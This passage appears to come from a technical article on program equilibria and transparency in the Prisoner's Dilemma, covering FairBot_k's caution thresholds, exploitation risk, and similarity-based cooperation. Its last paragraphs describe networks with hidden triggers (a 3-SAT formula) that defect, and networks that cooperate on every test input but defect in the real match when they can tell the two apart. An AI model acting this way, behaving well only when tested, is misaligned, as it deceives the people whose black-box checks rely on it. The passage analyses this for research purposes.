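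The threshold rises with the programs' caution. At a caution of 0.5, it is 0.14 for behavioral signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At a caution of 1, both kinds of signal have to identify the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.14 is only about 0.4 bits if uncertainty is measured in bits.

The table helps explain why so little information can be enough. FairBot_k cooperates with three of the eight programs. If it considered all eight equally likely, those three would have a total probability of 3/8, which is below a caution of 0.5, so it would defect against everyone. A weak signal can raise that total above 0.5 when the opponent is a copy of FairBot_k while leaving it below 0.5 when the opponent is DefectBot. At a caution of 1, even a small remaining chance that the opponent is DefectBot makes FairBot_k defect.

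These thresholds assume that the certificates do not fit. If they do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

With partial information, FairBot_k can also be exploited. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a caution of 0.5, it cooperates, so DefectBot exploits it if DefectBot is the real opponent. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the programs on the list, and the real opponent may not be one that FairBot_k would knowingly cooperate with. Each proof also assumes that the opponent knows exactly which program it faces. An equally uncertain opponent might defect even though it would have cooperated with full information. Greater caution reduces the risk of exploitation but requires more transparency.

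### Programs that look the same but act differently

Two networks could also compare themselves. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied games in which each program sees a single number that measures how different the two programs are. A program might cooperate if the number is small and defect if it is large. Two copies of this program cooperate. If one player switches to a program that defects, the number rises and the opponent defects too. This is a more tolerant version of CliqueBot, and it requires neither proofs nor a list of possible opponents. It works only if a change that makes a program defect also raises the number noticeably.

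Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this condition. Suppose that each player can always replace its program with one that sends the opponent the same signal but takes whichever action the player prefers. Then, if players don't randomize, the program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If two programs cooperated, one player could switch to a program that sends the same signal but defects. The opponent would still cooperate, and the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2.

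Players can make such replacements only if at least two programs, one for each action, share each signal. Eight programs can then have at most four different signals, so a signal that distinguishes all eight, even weakly, prevents these replacements.

A player who submits a neural network has far more than eight options, because the number of possible weight files is astronomical. Huge numbers of networks will therefore share the same short summary of behavior, and some of them may defect in the actual match. For example, random tests would almost certainly miss the inputs on which the network with a hidden 3-SAT formula defects. This means the low thresholds don't carry over directly to networks.

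Duclaux and colleagues mention black-box testing as an example. If an agent knows only how its opponent answers a set of test inputs, the opponent's author can choose a network that cooperates on all of them and defects on everything else. Testing deters this only if the network can't tell the real match's input from a test input.
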